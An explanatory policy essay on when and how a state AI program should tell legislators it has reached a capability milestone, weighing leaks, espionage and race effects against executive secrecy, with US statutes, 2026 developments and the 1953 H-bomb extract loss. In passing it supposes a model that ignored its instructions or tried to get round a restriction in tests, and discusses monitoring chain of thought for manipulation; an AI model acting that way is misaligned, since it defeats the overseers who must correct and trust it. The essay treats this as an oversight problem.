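# Telling legislators when a state AI program reaches a capability milestone: leak, espionage and race risks against the dangers of secrecy

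## What a capability notice is and what the law now requires

A state AI program is a project that a government runs, owns or directs to build or train advanced artificial intelligence. Much of the work would probably be secret, for the same reasons that governments hide weapons design and codebreaking. Legislators fund the program and write the laws that bind it, but they learn what it has achieved only if the executive branch tells them. A capability notice is a report to legislators that the program has reached a capability milestone, meaning a new level of ability in its AI. People disagree about who should receive such a notice, what it should contain and how soon it should arrive.

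The milestone should be defined more strictly, as a level of ability that the program or the legislature fixes in advance and that testers later find a system to have reached. If nobody fixes the level in advance, officials can describe any progress as more of the same and stay silent. The second condition is weaker, because a system can have an ability for months before anyone tests for it. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, faced the same problem when drafting a duty to notify legislators within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. They concede that if the duty starts from the executive's own finding, an executive can avoid giving notice by declining to make the finding, so they would tie the duty to authorisation instead. Nobody authorises an ability, so an AI program would need a substitute, perhaps a duty to run the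 agreed tests at set points, such as the end of every large training run, and report the result.

Suppose a government trains AI models at a guarded site. Before work begins, officials set a milestone, which is to build a system that can do most of the research work of the program's own developers. That means choosing experiments, writing and running the code, and interpreting the results, all to a standard that senior staff accept. Testers later give the newest model several hundred tasks that the developers did themselves the year before. It completes well over half of them, so the program has reached its milestone. No weapon has been fired, no spy has crossed a border, and the system has not touched anyone's network, so outsiders would see no change. But the program now has something like a second research staff, which it can copy and set to work on the next model.

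People who want to keep the notice narrow worry first about how many people would receive it. A report to two committees reaches dozens of members and then their staff, any of whom may talk to a reporter or be recruited or hacked by a foreign service. Even without technical details, news of success may help a rival, who then knows that the approach works and that money spent on it is less likely to be wasted. The news may also act as a race signal, meaning information about one program's progress that leads a rival, or the program's own government, to go faster or take more risk. Finally, the executive can always brief more people later, but it cannot undo a leak.

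People who want more legislators told fear executive overreach, in which the head of government or lower officials use the system beyond what law or the legislature has authorized. Earlier secret projects needed thousands of people, any of whom could refuse, resign or complain, but a program whose research staff is mostly software needs far fewer. Officials whose program has just passed a milestone also have reasons to play down the system's faults. A legislature cannot cut funds, call witnesses or change the law over a fact it does not know. It is also unclear how much secrecy helps, since a rival with a good source inside the program or one of its suppliers may hear of the milestone before the committee chairs do.

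### The channels and the clocks

The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee the US intelligence agencies and receive secret reports. For the most sensitive matters, the president can report to a smaller group, the Gang of Eight, which consists of the four party leaders in Congress and the chairs and ranking members (the senior members from the minority party) of the two intelligence committees. Military secrets mostly go to the congressional defense committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers.

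Covert action has the most developed rules. The term covers operations meant to influence events abroad while hiding the government's role, and 50 U.S.C. 3093 requires the president to report them to the intelligence committees, generally before they begin. In extraordinary circumstances the president can first notify only the Gang of Eight, but must notify the full committees within a set period. Many operations under military command are exempt as traditional military activities, though lawyers have argued for years about which operations the exemption covers.

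Military reporting deadlines vary. Under 10 U.S.C. 130f, the defense secretary must notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, a category that centres on killing or capturing particular individuals. Under 10 U.S.C. 484, senior officials brief the same committees quarterly on all offensive and significant defensive cyber operations. A separate provision, 10 U.S.C. 395, requires written notice of sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours. Malik and colleagues omit this provision, so they overstate the contrast between the two-day deadline for a raid on one person and the quarterly briefing on cyber operations. Their point about the committees is stronger. The same AI-driven operation would be reported to either the intelligence committees or the defense committees, depending on the legal authority behind it.

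| Event | Provision | Who hears | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | 50 U.S.C. 3093 | Intelligence committees, or at first the Gang of Eight | As a rule before it begins |
| Sensitive military operation | 10 U.S.C. 130f | Defense committees | Within 48 hours, in writing |
| Sensitive military cyber operation | 10 U.S.C. 395 | Defense committees | Within 48 hours, in writing |
| Offensive and significant defensive cyber operations | 10 U.S.C. 484 | Defense committees | Quarterly briefing |

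All four events are operations, and the invented program has only run a successful test. That test would not trigger any of these deadlines. If officials later used the model in a covert action, section 3093 would apply to that action, and the committees might learn of the model that way.

The executive still has some duties. The National Security Act generally requires it to keep the intelligence committees fully and currently informed of intelligence activities. If an intelligence agency ran the hypothetical program, its overseers could argue that this duty covers the milestone, and the agency's lawyers could answer that a laboratory result is not an intelligence activity. Setting a deadline in hours or days would not settle that argument. If the Pentagon ran it as a special access program, its term for work under extra-tight secrecy, 10 U.S.C. 119 would require a notice to the defense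 committees 30 days before the program started and a report every year afterwards. Those committees would then have the valuable knowledge that the program existed, but they might still wait months to hear that it had succeeded. A civilian department with no intelligence role could fall outside both arrangements. So the same finding might reach the intelligence committees, the defense committees, or neither, depending on which agency ran the program.

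Other democracies offer less oversight than their reputations suggest. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six countries and concluded that at most one, the pair of US intelligence committees, could lawfully receive a notice about a particular operation that was under way or about to start, and then only for operations under intelligence law. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can look at an operational matter only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is not ongoing. Australia's committee has no power to review particular operations. French law withholds both current operations and the instructions behind them. Canada is less restrictive. A minister there can delay a review while an activity continues, but must give reasons, and the bar lifts when the activity ends. The paper is a preprint about cyber weapons and relies on its authors' own coding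 of the statutes. A milestone is arguably not an operation, so a British or Australian minister would have a weaker legal excuse for withholding one, but that does not create a duty to disclose it by a certain date.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The United States has not announced a program like the hypothetical one. Its Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to train scientific models on federal data. Public institutions abroad have trained and released language models, as Switzerland's federal institutes of technology did in 2025. Those projects work largely in the open, so they have little need for secret notices. Public sources cannot establish whether a secret program exists somewhere.

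The administration did ask Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. A state program would need that kind of hardware, although buying computers falls far short of training a frontier model. The request was part of a $350 billion package outside the ordinary budget process, and by late November Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* was reporting that the package had reached a dead end.

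The Pentagon also has a committee on very advanced AI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* described the compromise text of the fiscal 2026 defense act before the final votes. The text required the defense secretary to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, co-chaired by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee handles policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means, roughly, AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. The deputy secretary must send the defense committees one report on its findings by January 31, 2027. Nothing in DefenseScoop's account suggests that anyone would have to report again if a Pentagon system passed a milestone after that.

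Most of this year's activity has been inside the executive branch. A June 2026 executive order deals with classified benchmarks for frontier models, the most capable systems. Such benchmarks could be used to test whether a program has reached a milestone, but who is told the result would be a separate decision. Intelligence agencies have also sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. If they get that role, the intelligence committees will have a better claim to see the scores.

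On September 29, Trump signed an order directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. Researchers normally use the term only for AI far beyond human ability, but in US government documents since that date it covers the whole field, including chatbots, so it cannot be used to name a milestone.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It coordinates policy and will not function as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's role, which gives it until about February 1, 2027, counting from the announcement. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence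 Force'* adds that the reported charter raises the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards. Under such a requirement, companies would inform the executive branch, while the Force's own report goes to the president. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress.

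The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in late September follows the same pattern. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of an independent board committee by January 31. Auditors and boards can catch many problems inside a company, but they don't oversee a program that the government runs itself.

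Legislators can also seek information themselves, for example by asking the firms that build a program's data centers, but this has become harder. Trump has directed federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information about their work and to handle those requests jointly, according to a summary beside Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. If the White House learns of requests before they are answered, it has more control over what Congress learns, so an explicit duty to notify legislators matters more.

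The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee reported on May 20, has eleven sections on AI. Their headings cover AI in targeting, research on inadvertent escalation, security vulnerabilities, the export of AI technology and a ban on certain models. No heading refers to an American system reaching a level of ability. The closest is Section 705, "Reports on novel uses of artificial intelligence technology," but its subject is use, and a program can have a remarkable ability long before putting it to any novel use.

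The same bill includes a report tied to an event. Section 307 would require the director of national intelligence to notify the intelligence committees in writing "immediately" on declassifying information about intelligence sources, methods or activities, and to enclose a copy. A similar clause triggered by a test result instead of a declassification would be a capability notice. The bill would also let legislators see some spending information, because the amounts for intelligence work are in a classified schedule that members can consult. A budget line shows that a program exists and how big it is, but little about whether it works.

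The House intelligence committee approved its own version in July. Vance (2026), in *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*, lists AI, financial accountability and oversight reforms among the bill's priorities. According to JNS's *House panel advances intelligence bill requiring new Iran threat assessment*, the bill was heading to the House floor. No agreed version of the two bills had appeared by early December.

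### The Harrigan amendment

A June proposal by Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina came closer to the subject. His amendment to the House's fiscal 2027 defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The amendment defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains, including nuclear and biological applications, cyber offense, persuasion, research and development, and self-improvement. The officer would also maintain definitions for tiers of AGI, emphasizing the abilities that matter most to national security. One of these is advanced research and development that produces increasingly powerful AI, which is the same milestone as in the invented case.

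The officer would also assess the value of a centralized, highly secure, Department-led project to develop AGI. Harrigan's list of what the assessment must examine covers chain of command, size and location, staff and resources, physical and cyber security, measures against Chinese and other espionage, emergency plans, and geopolitics, but not oversight by Congress.

The draft sets out levels of ability and a possible program that might reach them, but no clause connects the two. The defense secretary would report to the armed services committees on a fixed schedule, within 180 days of enactment, again within another 180 days, and then every year. The reports would measure progress against "benchmarks" and "milestones," but those words refer to the Pentagon office's own duties, such as preparing plans and running exercises. The classified annex deals with Chinese military AI, export controls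 and countermeasures. A dedicated cell would monitor China's progress continuously, but nobody would have to tell Congress when an American system reached one of the levels. If that had happened the week after an annual report, the armed services committees could have waited nearly a year to hear. The amendment's reports do not go to the intelligence committees.

A scheduled annual report has the advantage that its arrival reveals nothing, whereas an unscheduled secret briefing may tell an observant rival that something has happened. A drafter could keep this advantage and avoid most of the delay by making the scheduled reports much more frequent, perhaps monthly, and requiring each one to state whether any system has reached a tier.

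It is unclear what became of the amendment. Harrigan submitted it to the Rules Committee, which decides which amendments the full House may vote on. The House passed its defense bill on July 22, 219 to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department but does not mention an AGI initiative. The article covers only some provisions of a very long bill, so the omission proves little. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate on that chamber's own bill failed on July 14, 50 to 46.

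By late November the leaders of the two armed services committees were negotiating a common text regardless. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the act's future uncertain. If the negotiators fail, the bill lapses when this Congress ends in early January and Democrats take control of both chambers. Democrats have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon. Committee leadership will also change, so if the invented program sent a notice in December and a follow-up in January, the two would go to different chairs.

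## Sorting what a notice would tell a rival

Suppose the officials who run the invented program write their notice in December and include everything. They report that the program exists, that its newest model can do most of its developers' research work, and when testers confirmed this. They describe the training method and how much computing power it used. They say where they keep the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. They also list unfixed security weaknesses, describe several tests in which the model ignored its instructions, and explain how the government plans to use it.

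A classified document takes the marking of its most secret paragraph, so one page on the method could keep the whole notice from people who only need to know the capability level and the planned use. It helps to ask what a rival would gain from each fact and how much of it the rival could already work out. The rival here is a foreign government with its own AI researchers, plenty of computing power and a good intelligence service.

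### What a rival can see from outside

A large training site is hard to hide. It needs a great deal of electricity, a lot of cooling equipment and many thousands of chips, so the suppliers, the utility and the neighbours all know something about it. Even people without spies can estimate who owns how much hardware. *Our latest work*, a running list from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, includes an April 2026 tool for exploring who owns AI chips. A government that bought through contractors would be only slightly harder to track, since few firms make the chips.

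Colleagues also notice when well-known researchers leave their companies for employers they won't name and stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that papers on nuclear fission had vanished from Western journals, took this as a sign of secret work on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. So a competent rival gains fairly little from confirmation that the program exists, though it does gain some certainty, because from outside the program's building could be for codebreaking or nuclear simulation.

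The computing power used to train a particular model is much harder to infer than the size of the site. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute for hundreds of models. It has a figure for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, but it labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative and gives none for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A rival with the exact number would know roughly what it would cost to copy the result. A surprisingly small number would help the rival more than the news that the result was possible, because it would mean that somebody had found a way to use less computing power.

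An overseer can get most of the benefit without knowing the size of the training run. Companies already time their safety tests by growth in "effective compute," or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's framework called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Telling a committee that "effective compute has doubled since the last test" lets it know that another test is due without letting a spy work out the size of the training run.

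The level itself would be the hardest fact for a rival to learn from outside, because the tests happen on computers indoors. The headline result would give the rival proof that the level can be reached and a way to judge how far behind it is. The full results would reveal much more. In the invented case, the test tasks are jobs the developers did the year before, so a list of them would effectively describe the program's own research, and the scores for each task would show where the system still fails.

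A rival learns almost nothing useful from the date of one milestone, but with the dates of two it can work out the program's pace. But an overseer needs the date to check how long officials waited before reporting, and the month is enough for that.

### What a rival could copy, steal or sabotage

How much the method helps a rival depends on how much detail is disclosed. Naming the approach gives the rival a research direction. A written recipe also saves it experiments, and code saves it most of the engineering. A recipe can be short. For example, the extract on the hydrogen bomb that an American physicist lost in 1953 was six pages long.

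A rival that knows where the weights are stored could try to recruit a technician at that site, break into its network, or cut its power at a bad moment. If it stole the weights, every other secret in the notice would be much less valuable, since the rival could run the model and see for itself. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing weights. A state program would start with that help, but it would also attract more determined thieves. Legislators don't need the site's address, but they do need to know whether an independent team has tried to steal the weights as a test and how far it got.

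Unfixed security weaknesses are almost as dangerous to reveal, and describing a repair can be as bad as describing the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report on security fixes for the Firefox browser whose code was public before users received them. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A notice describing a repair could therefore help an attacker until the program has made that repair in every copy.

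Disclosing that the model ignored its instructions in some tests, or tried to get round a restriction, does not help anyone break in, although officials may be tempted to group such safety failures with information that does. A rival might respond by checking its own systems for the same fault, which would probably be good for everyone. The exact prompts and conditions that produced the failure are more sensitive, since someone could use them to provoke it again.

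A rival would learn little from a plan to use the model to help develop the next one, because the rival would already assume this. But if officials plan to use the model against a particular foreign network, a leak would let the target repair its defences, so that plan would deserve at least as much protection as the method.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

News of success alone might help a rival through what Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls a "four minute mile" effect, in which other labs put in more effort once one lab has shown that something can be done. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of release with limited public information. Another is OpenAI's o1, which several labs followed within months.

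The o1 case is a good test because OpenAI published the model's results but deliberately hid some of its output. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 12, 2024) presented o1, a model that works through a problem in a long written "chain of thought" before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of problems at the first attempt, against 12% for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the chain of thought and listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons.

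Ten weeks later, on November 20, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) released a preview of its own reasoning model online and claimed that it matched o1-preview on AIME. OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 45%, was an early version open to users, and OpenAI had not yet released the stronger o1. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described the method. An experimental version, R1-Zero, started at 15.6% on the same exam and reached 77.9% by the end of training.

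The core of the recipe is simple. R1-Zero writes 16 answers to each question, and a program checks them and gives each a reward, mostly for being right. The training algorithm, GRPO, turns each reward into a score by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes answers with positive scores slightly more likely and the others slightly less likely, and repeats this over thousands of rounds. No human writes example solutions for R1-Zero to imitate. But the recipe only worked because DeepSeek already had a strong base model, V3, and the infrastructure to run the training at scale.

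The dates show that hiding the raw reasoning gave OpenAI a lead of about four months at most on mathematics tests, but they don't establish that the announcement caused R1. DeepSeek's researchers had published GRPO in early 2024, well before o1 appeared, and their release of a preview after only ten weeks suggests that they had already made some progress. The press had also been reporting since the summer on a reasoning project at OpenAI, code-named Strawberry. We can't observe what would have happened without the announcement, so any estimate of its contribution is a guess.

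OpenAI also revealed far more than the milestone itself. It said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the chain of thought, and it published charts showing o1's score rising steadily with more computing power for training or thinking time. A competitor could learn from this which direction to pursue and why it was worth spending money on. Anyone could also question o1-preview from the first day and study its answers. A notice that stated only the level a secret model had reached would give a rival none of this.

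When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept the details of its training secret, but the announcement showed that such a model was possible. Yet *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on a coding benchmark called WeirdML, found that more than a year passed before a freely downloadable model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, matched GPT-4. It also found that R1 arrived four months after o1-preview but did not fully catch up. Rivals knew in both cases that the capability was feasible, but the delay after GPT-4 was about three times as long. Money, chips and engineering probably explain much of that difference, and a rival would not gain any of them from a notice.

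The news would help rivals most where they doubt that something can be done. They have little reason to doubt the hypothetical milestone. Epoch AI's essay already treats the use of AI to speed up AI research as something that works a little and will probably matter much more within a few years, and any serious rival will have read as much. So learning in 2026 that automated research is feasible would help a rival only modestly. Whether the news would frighten a government into going faster is a separate question.

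### How long the facts stay valuable

A fact's shelf life is how long keeping it secret still denies a rival something. It can end because the rival learns the fact another way, or because the rival reaches the same capability level and no longer needs to be told that the level is possible.

Private companies often announce what their AI can do, which tells rivals that a capability level is possible. OpenAI published o1's scores while it was still holding the model back. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, but the model's hacking scores were public, including 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities. If a company announced next spring that its AI did most of its researchers' work, rivals would already know that the invented program's level was possible.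 The remaining secret would be that the government had such an AI too.

The best public evidence of how long a rival needs to catch up is the lag between closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI put this lag at four months on average. For each day from January 1 to May 28, its analysts found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model, then counted the days since. The average rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching up with.

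Tests of hacking ability give somewhat longer lags. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like a closed model from four months earlier on short tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on long simulated attacks against whole networks. Open-weight models from most of 2025 had been six to ten months behind. By October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its cyber index.

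The measured gap between a model and the frontier depends heavily on the choice of test. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, but the gap was about two months on the results DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI's tests included some that were not public, so no developer could have tuned a model to those. *How far behind are open models* likewise found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

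There are several reasons to doubt that any of these lags applies to a secret state program. The lags are measured from a model's release, which may come long after the company finished building it. *GLM-5.3*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, estimates that Z.ai releases models within days while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes an equal one in August and releases it the same week. The published lag would be four months, but the real one would be seven. Officials who notify Congress within days of a test should use the seven-month figure.

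Competitors also learn from released products. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from its Claude models, and according to Epoch AI's essay, this sort of copying can cut the computing power a lab needs several-fold. Nobody outside a secret program can send its model questions, so a rival would have to do more of the work itself and would take longer to catch up.

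The lag could be shorter for a hostile government than for the companies that release open models, because the government might have a secret program ahead of anything its companies publish. It could also steal the weights, which would reduce the lag to zero. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026, and that it does not cover other abilities. A program whose AI does its own research might pull further ahead, so past lags may be a poor guide to the milestone at issue.

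A working estimate from this evidence is that the capability level stays sensitive for six months to a year, and much less if a company announces the same thing first. Anyone who wants to keep the level secret for five years should have to explain why this case is so different. The method probably stays sensitive for longer, because a rival can match the result without learning how the program got there, and the program's method may still be cheaper than the rival's. The location of the weights stays sensitive for as long as they are there.

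### Ranking the facts

A committee deciding whether to question, fund or restrict the program needs to know what the system can do and what the executive plans to do with it. The training method would rarely change the committee's decision, and few members could judge it. They do need to know if the method has made the system harder to supervise. For example, they could ask whether the program's staff can still read the model's reasoning, without asking how the staff trained it. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users partly so that its own staff could one day monitor it for signs of manipulation.

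An overseer next needs to know about safety failures. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends setting the threshold for reporting an ability below the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable, so that there is time to act. She lists the project's board, named executive officials and two internal teams as recipients, so legislators would have to add themselves to the list.

The ranks below are judgements for the invented program. The program's existence ranks fourth for an overseer, assuming the committee has already approved its budget, but it would rank first for a committee that had never heard of the program. The planned use would move up to second in sensitivity if the notice named a foreign target.

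| Fact | Sensitivity (1 = highest) | Use to an overseer (1 = highest) | Rough shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are and how the program guards them | 1 | 9 | As long as the weights stay there |
| Security weaknesses not yet fixed | 2 | 7 | Until the program repairs every copy |
| Method | 3 | 8 | A year or more |
| Planned use | 4 | 2 | Until the use becomes visible or officials drop it |
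| Level reached, headline only | 5 | 1 | Six months to a year, less if a company announces the same |
| Computing power used | 6 | 6 | About as long as the level |
| Safety failures, without the prompts that caused them | 7 | 3 | Until other developers report similar failures |
| Date of the test | 8 | 5 | A few months |
| That the program exists | 9 | 4 | Often over before the notice, for a large site |

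## Judging the risk of leaks and spying among legislators and staff

How much a leak would hurt the invented program depends partly on which fact gets out and how. A secret can leave Congress in four ways. A member or aide may give it to a reporter on purpose, to win an argument or expose something that seems wrong. Someone may let it slip in conversation or on television, as Senator Edwin Johnson did in 1949 when he mentioned work on a far bigger atomic bomb. Someone may lose a document or leave it where others can read it. A foreign intelligence service may recruit an aide or break into a computer.

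Leaks to the press, spying and lost documents tend to expose different information. A member who wanted to stop the program would tell a reporter that the AI now does most of its developers' research, because voters would care about that. The member would be less likely to leak a training recipe, which would make a dull story and which few members could explain. A spy would want the recipe and the location where the program keeps its weights. A lost document exposes whatever its author put in it.

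The program would also discover a press leak sooner than it would discover spying. Managers would know about a newspaper story the day it ran, but if an aide photographed the notice for a foreign service, the program might spend years guarding something its rival had already read. The public record of leaks consists mostly of newspaper stories, so it is a poor guide to spying.

### The H-bomb pages that went missing in 1953

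*John Wheeler's H-bomb blues* (Wellerstein, 2019) uses FBI files to reconstruct how the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy lost control of a highly valuable secret about the hydrogen bomb. In the early 1950s the committee oversaw the nuclear program for both chambers of Congress. Its chief of staff, William Borden, was a recent Yale law graduate who thought the country needed far more atomic weapons. Physicists had split bitterly over whether to build the hydrogen bomb, and Borden suspected J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime bomb laboratory and opposed the new weapon, of holding it back.

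During 1952 Borden and his assistants wrote a history to prove it. They collected minutes, memos and even secret patent applications, with help from scientists who worked for the air force and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that made the bombs. They put everything in date order so that it would look impartial. The finished history, 91 pages long and top secret, explained how the first successful H-bomb design had come about. Security officers normally keep such information in separate pieces so that nobody sees the whole without needing to. Borden's staff noted in the introduction that, as far as they knew, no similar document existed.

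The staff chose the physicist John Wheeler to check the most technical part. He ran an H-bomb project at Princeton and had been one of their confidential sources for months. Top-secret papers had to travel with an armed guard, but the six-page extract for Wheeler was marked only secret, so the staff could send it by registered mail. Wheeler later listed five facts in it, including that the United States was on the way to a successful weapon, that a certain fuel was useful, that compressing the fuel helped, and that radiation could do the compressing. The idea of using radiation had freed American designers from an approach that didn't work.

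On January 6, 1953, Wheeler signed the extract out of his office safe. He put it in a white envelope, put that in a manila envelope with another classified paper, and packed both in his suitcase. He was due in Washington the next day and took an overnight train from Philadelphia. He buttoned the curtains of his berth, read the extract, pencilled some notes in the margins and finished soon after eleven. He believed he then put it back, and he slept with the suitcase wedged between himself and the wall.

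In the morning Wheeler took the manila envelope into the toilet, pushed it behind some pipes, and walked out without it. By the time he remembered, another man was in the stall. Wheeler climbed onto a washstand and peered through the grate in the door to check that the man wasn't reading. He rushed in after the man left and recovered the envelope. When he opened it about half an hour later, the other classified paper was there, but the white envelope was gone.

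Wheeler searched the car with the porter, checked the station's lost-and-found office, and then told Borden, who called the FBI around noon. Borden did not call the AEC, which heard about the loss from FBI agents two days later. Agents traced passengers, took the railway car apart and learned that the railway's rubbish went into a vat of lye. They concluded that Wheeler had probably left the pages out of the envelope and that somebody had thrown them away, but they could not rule out a spy. The extract has never turned up in a foreign archive. Wellerstein adds that Soviet agencies have boasted of their other atomic thefts since the Cold War, so they would probably have claimed this one too.

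The loss caused immediate political damage. AEC officials told President Eisenhower that Congress had lost the secret of the H-bomb, and at a social event he berated Senator William Knowland, a committee member who knew nothing about it. The chairman, and apparently his late predecessor, had approved the history, but the staff seem not to have told any of the other 16 members that it existed. Borden offered to take the blame at a closed session, and the committee dismissed him. The AEC reprimanded Wheeler but kept him because he was too useful to lose. That November Borden wrote to the FBI accusing Oppenheimer of being, more probably than not, a Soviet agent, and the hearing that followed ended Oppenheimer's access to nuclear secrets.

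People who want narrow notices can fairly cite this as a case of reckless staff, but notifying fewer members would not have prevented it. Sixteen of the eighteen members knew nothing about it, and that may have made things worse, since any of them could have asked why the committee needed bomb physics to show that the AEC had been slow, when dates and decisions would have been enough. The damage came from gathering the method in one document and then lowering the classification of an extract so that it could be mailed. Each branch could also blame the other, since congressional staff wrote and mailed the extract, and a scientist whom the executive had cleared for nuclear secrets left it on a train.

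### What Congress does now

Members of Congress need no security clearance. Snider explained in *Sharing Secrets with Lawmakers* (1997), a CIA monograph, that their election entitles them to see intelligence, although agencies give far more of it to some committees than to others. Staff need a clearance and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (updated May 2026) sets out the current rules, which differ between the chambers.

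| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy oath for members | Yes, once in each two-year Congress | None |
| Status of the security manual | Recommendations | Binding on Senate employees |
| Cleared personal aides | Two per member | Two per senator, three for those on certain national security panels; party leaders can waive the limit |
| Top-secret papers | Only in a certified secure room | In an approved safe or vault, never in a senator's personal office |
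| Who looks into a suspected breach | Sergeant at Arms and the Ethics Committee | Office of Senate Security and the Ethics Committee |

Two aides for each of the 435 representatives and 100 senators would make 1,070 people, before counting committee staff. Few of them would see a capability notice, and officials can reduce the number further through the marking they choose. Personal aides in the House, including those a member shares with a committee, cannot hold a clearance for Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category that mostly protects intelligence sources and methods. If a notice had that marking, representatives would have only committee staff to advise them on it.

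Committees also differ in how freely they share information. A representative who is not on the House Intelligence Committee has to ask its chair for access. The chair consults the ranking member and may allow full access, partial access, a briefing or nothing. The committee also decides whether the visitor may take notes or bring a cleared aide, and it can restrict access at the executive branch's request. The House Armed Services Committee, by contrast, aims to give access to any representative who asks and has a need to know. The agency that runs a program largely determines which committee hears about it, so the choice of agency would also affect how far a notice could spread within the House.

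The rules control paper documents better than conversation. If the staff of 1953 had worked under today's rules and marked the extract correctly, Wheeler would probably have had to read it in a guarded room. Senate staff may not discuss classified matters on open phone lines, or anything above the Secret level in a senator's personal office, but no rule can stop an aide from describing a briefing to a reporter.

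Enforcement is also weak. Each chamber investigates its own people, and the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel relied on that protection in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. A chamber can still censure or expel a member, and voters and colleagues may punish one. Snider thought these were strong restraints for most members. But he also recounts an analyst's briefing of a member new to national security. The member said the public needed to know what she had just heard. When the analyst reminded her that it was classified, she answered, "Well, I'm declassifying it." Her staff talked her out of it.

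### Why the leak counts can't settle the argument

Congress and the executive branch have long blamed each other for leaks. Investigators seldom find the source, so their work has not settled the dispute. *Classified Intelligence Leaks, 2001-2008* (Aftergood 2009) includes a written answer from the FBI's director to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Between September 2001 and February 2008, the bureau opened and closed 85 investigations of classified intelligence leaks to the media, and none led to a prosecution. Another 21 were still open.

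*FBI Found 14 Intel Leak Suspects in Past 5 Years* (Aftergood, 2010) reports that intelligence agencies sent the Justice Department 183 complaints about leaks, known as referrals, between 2005 and 2009. The FBI opened 26 investigations, some on its own initiative, and identified 14 suspects, none of whom had been charged when the FBI reported to senators. According to the FBI, the most common problem was that the agency had not identified everybody with authorized access to the information, so investigators had nowhere to start. The FBI had some reason to blame the agencies' paperwork, because the senators wanted more punishment for leaks. Still, its explanation is plausible, and it supports keeping a complete written list of everyone who receives a notice. The Senate Intelligence Committee already keeps such a record when it shares classified material with other senators.

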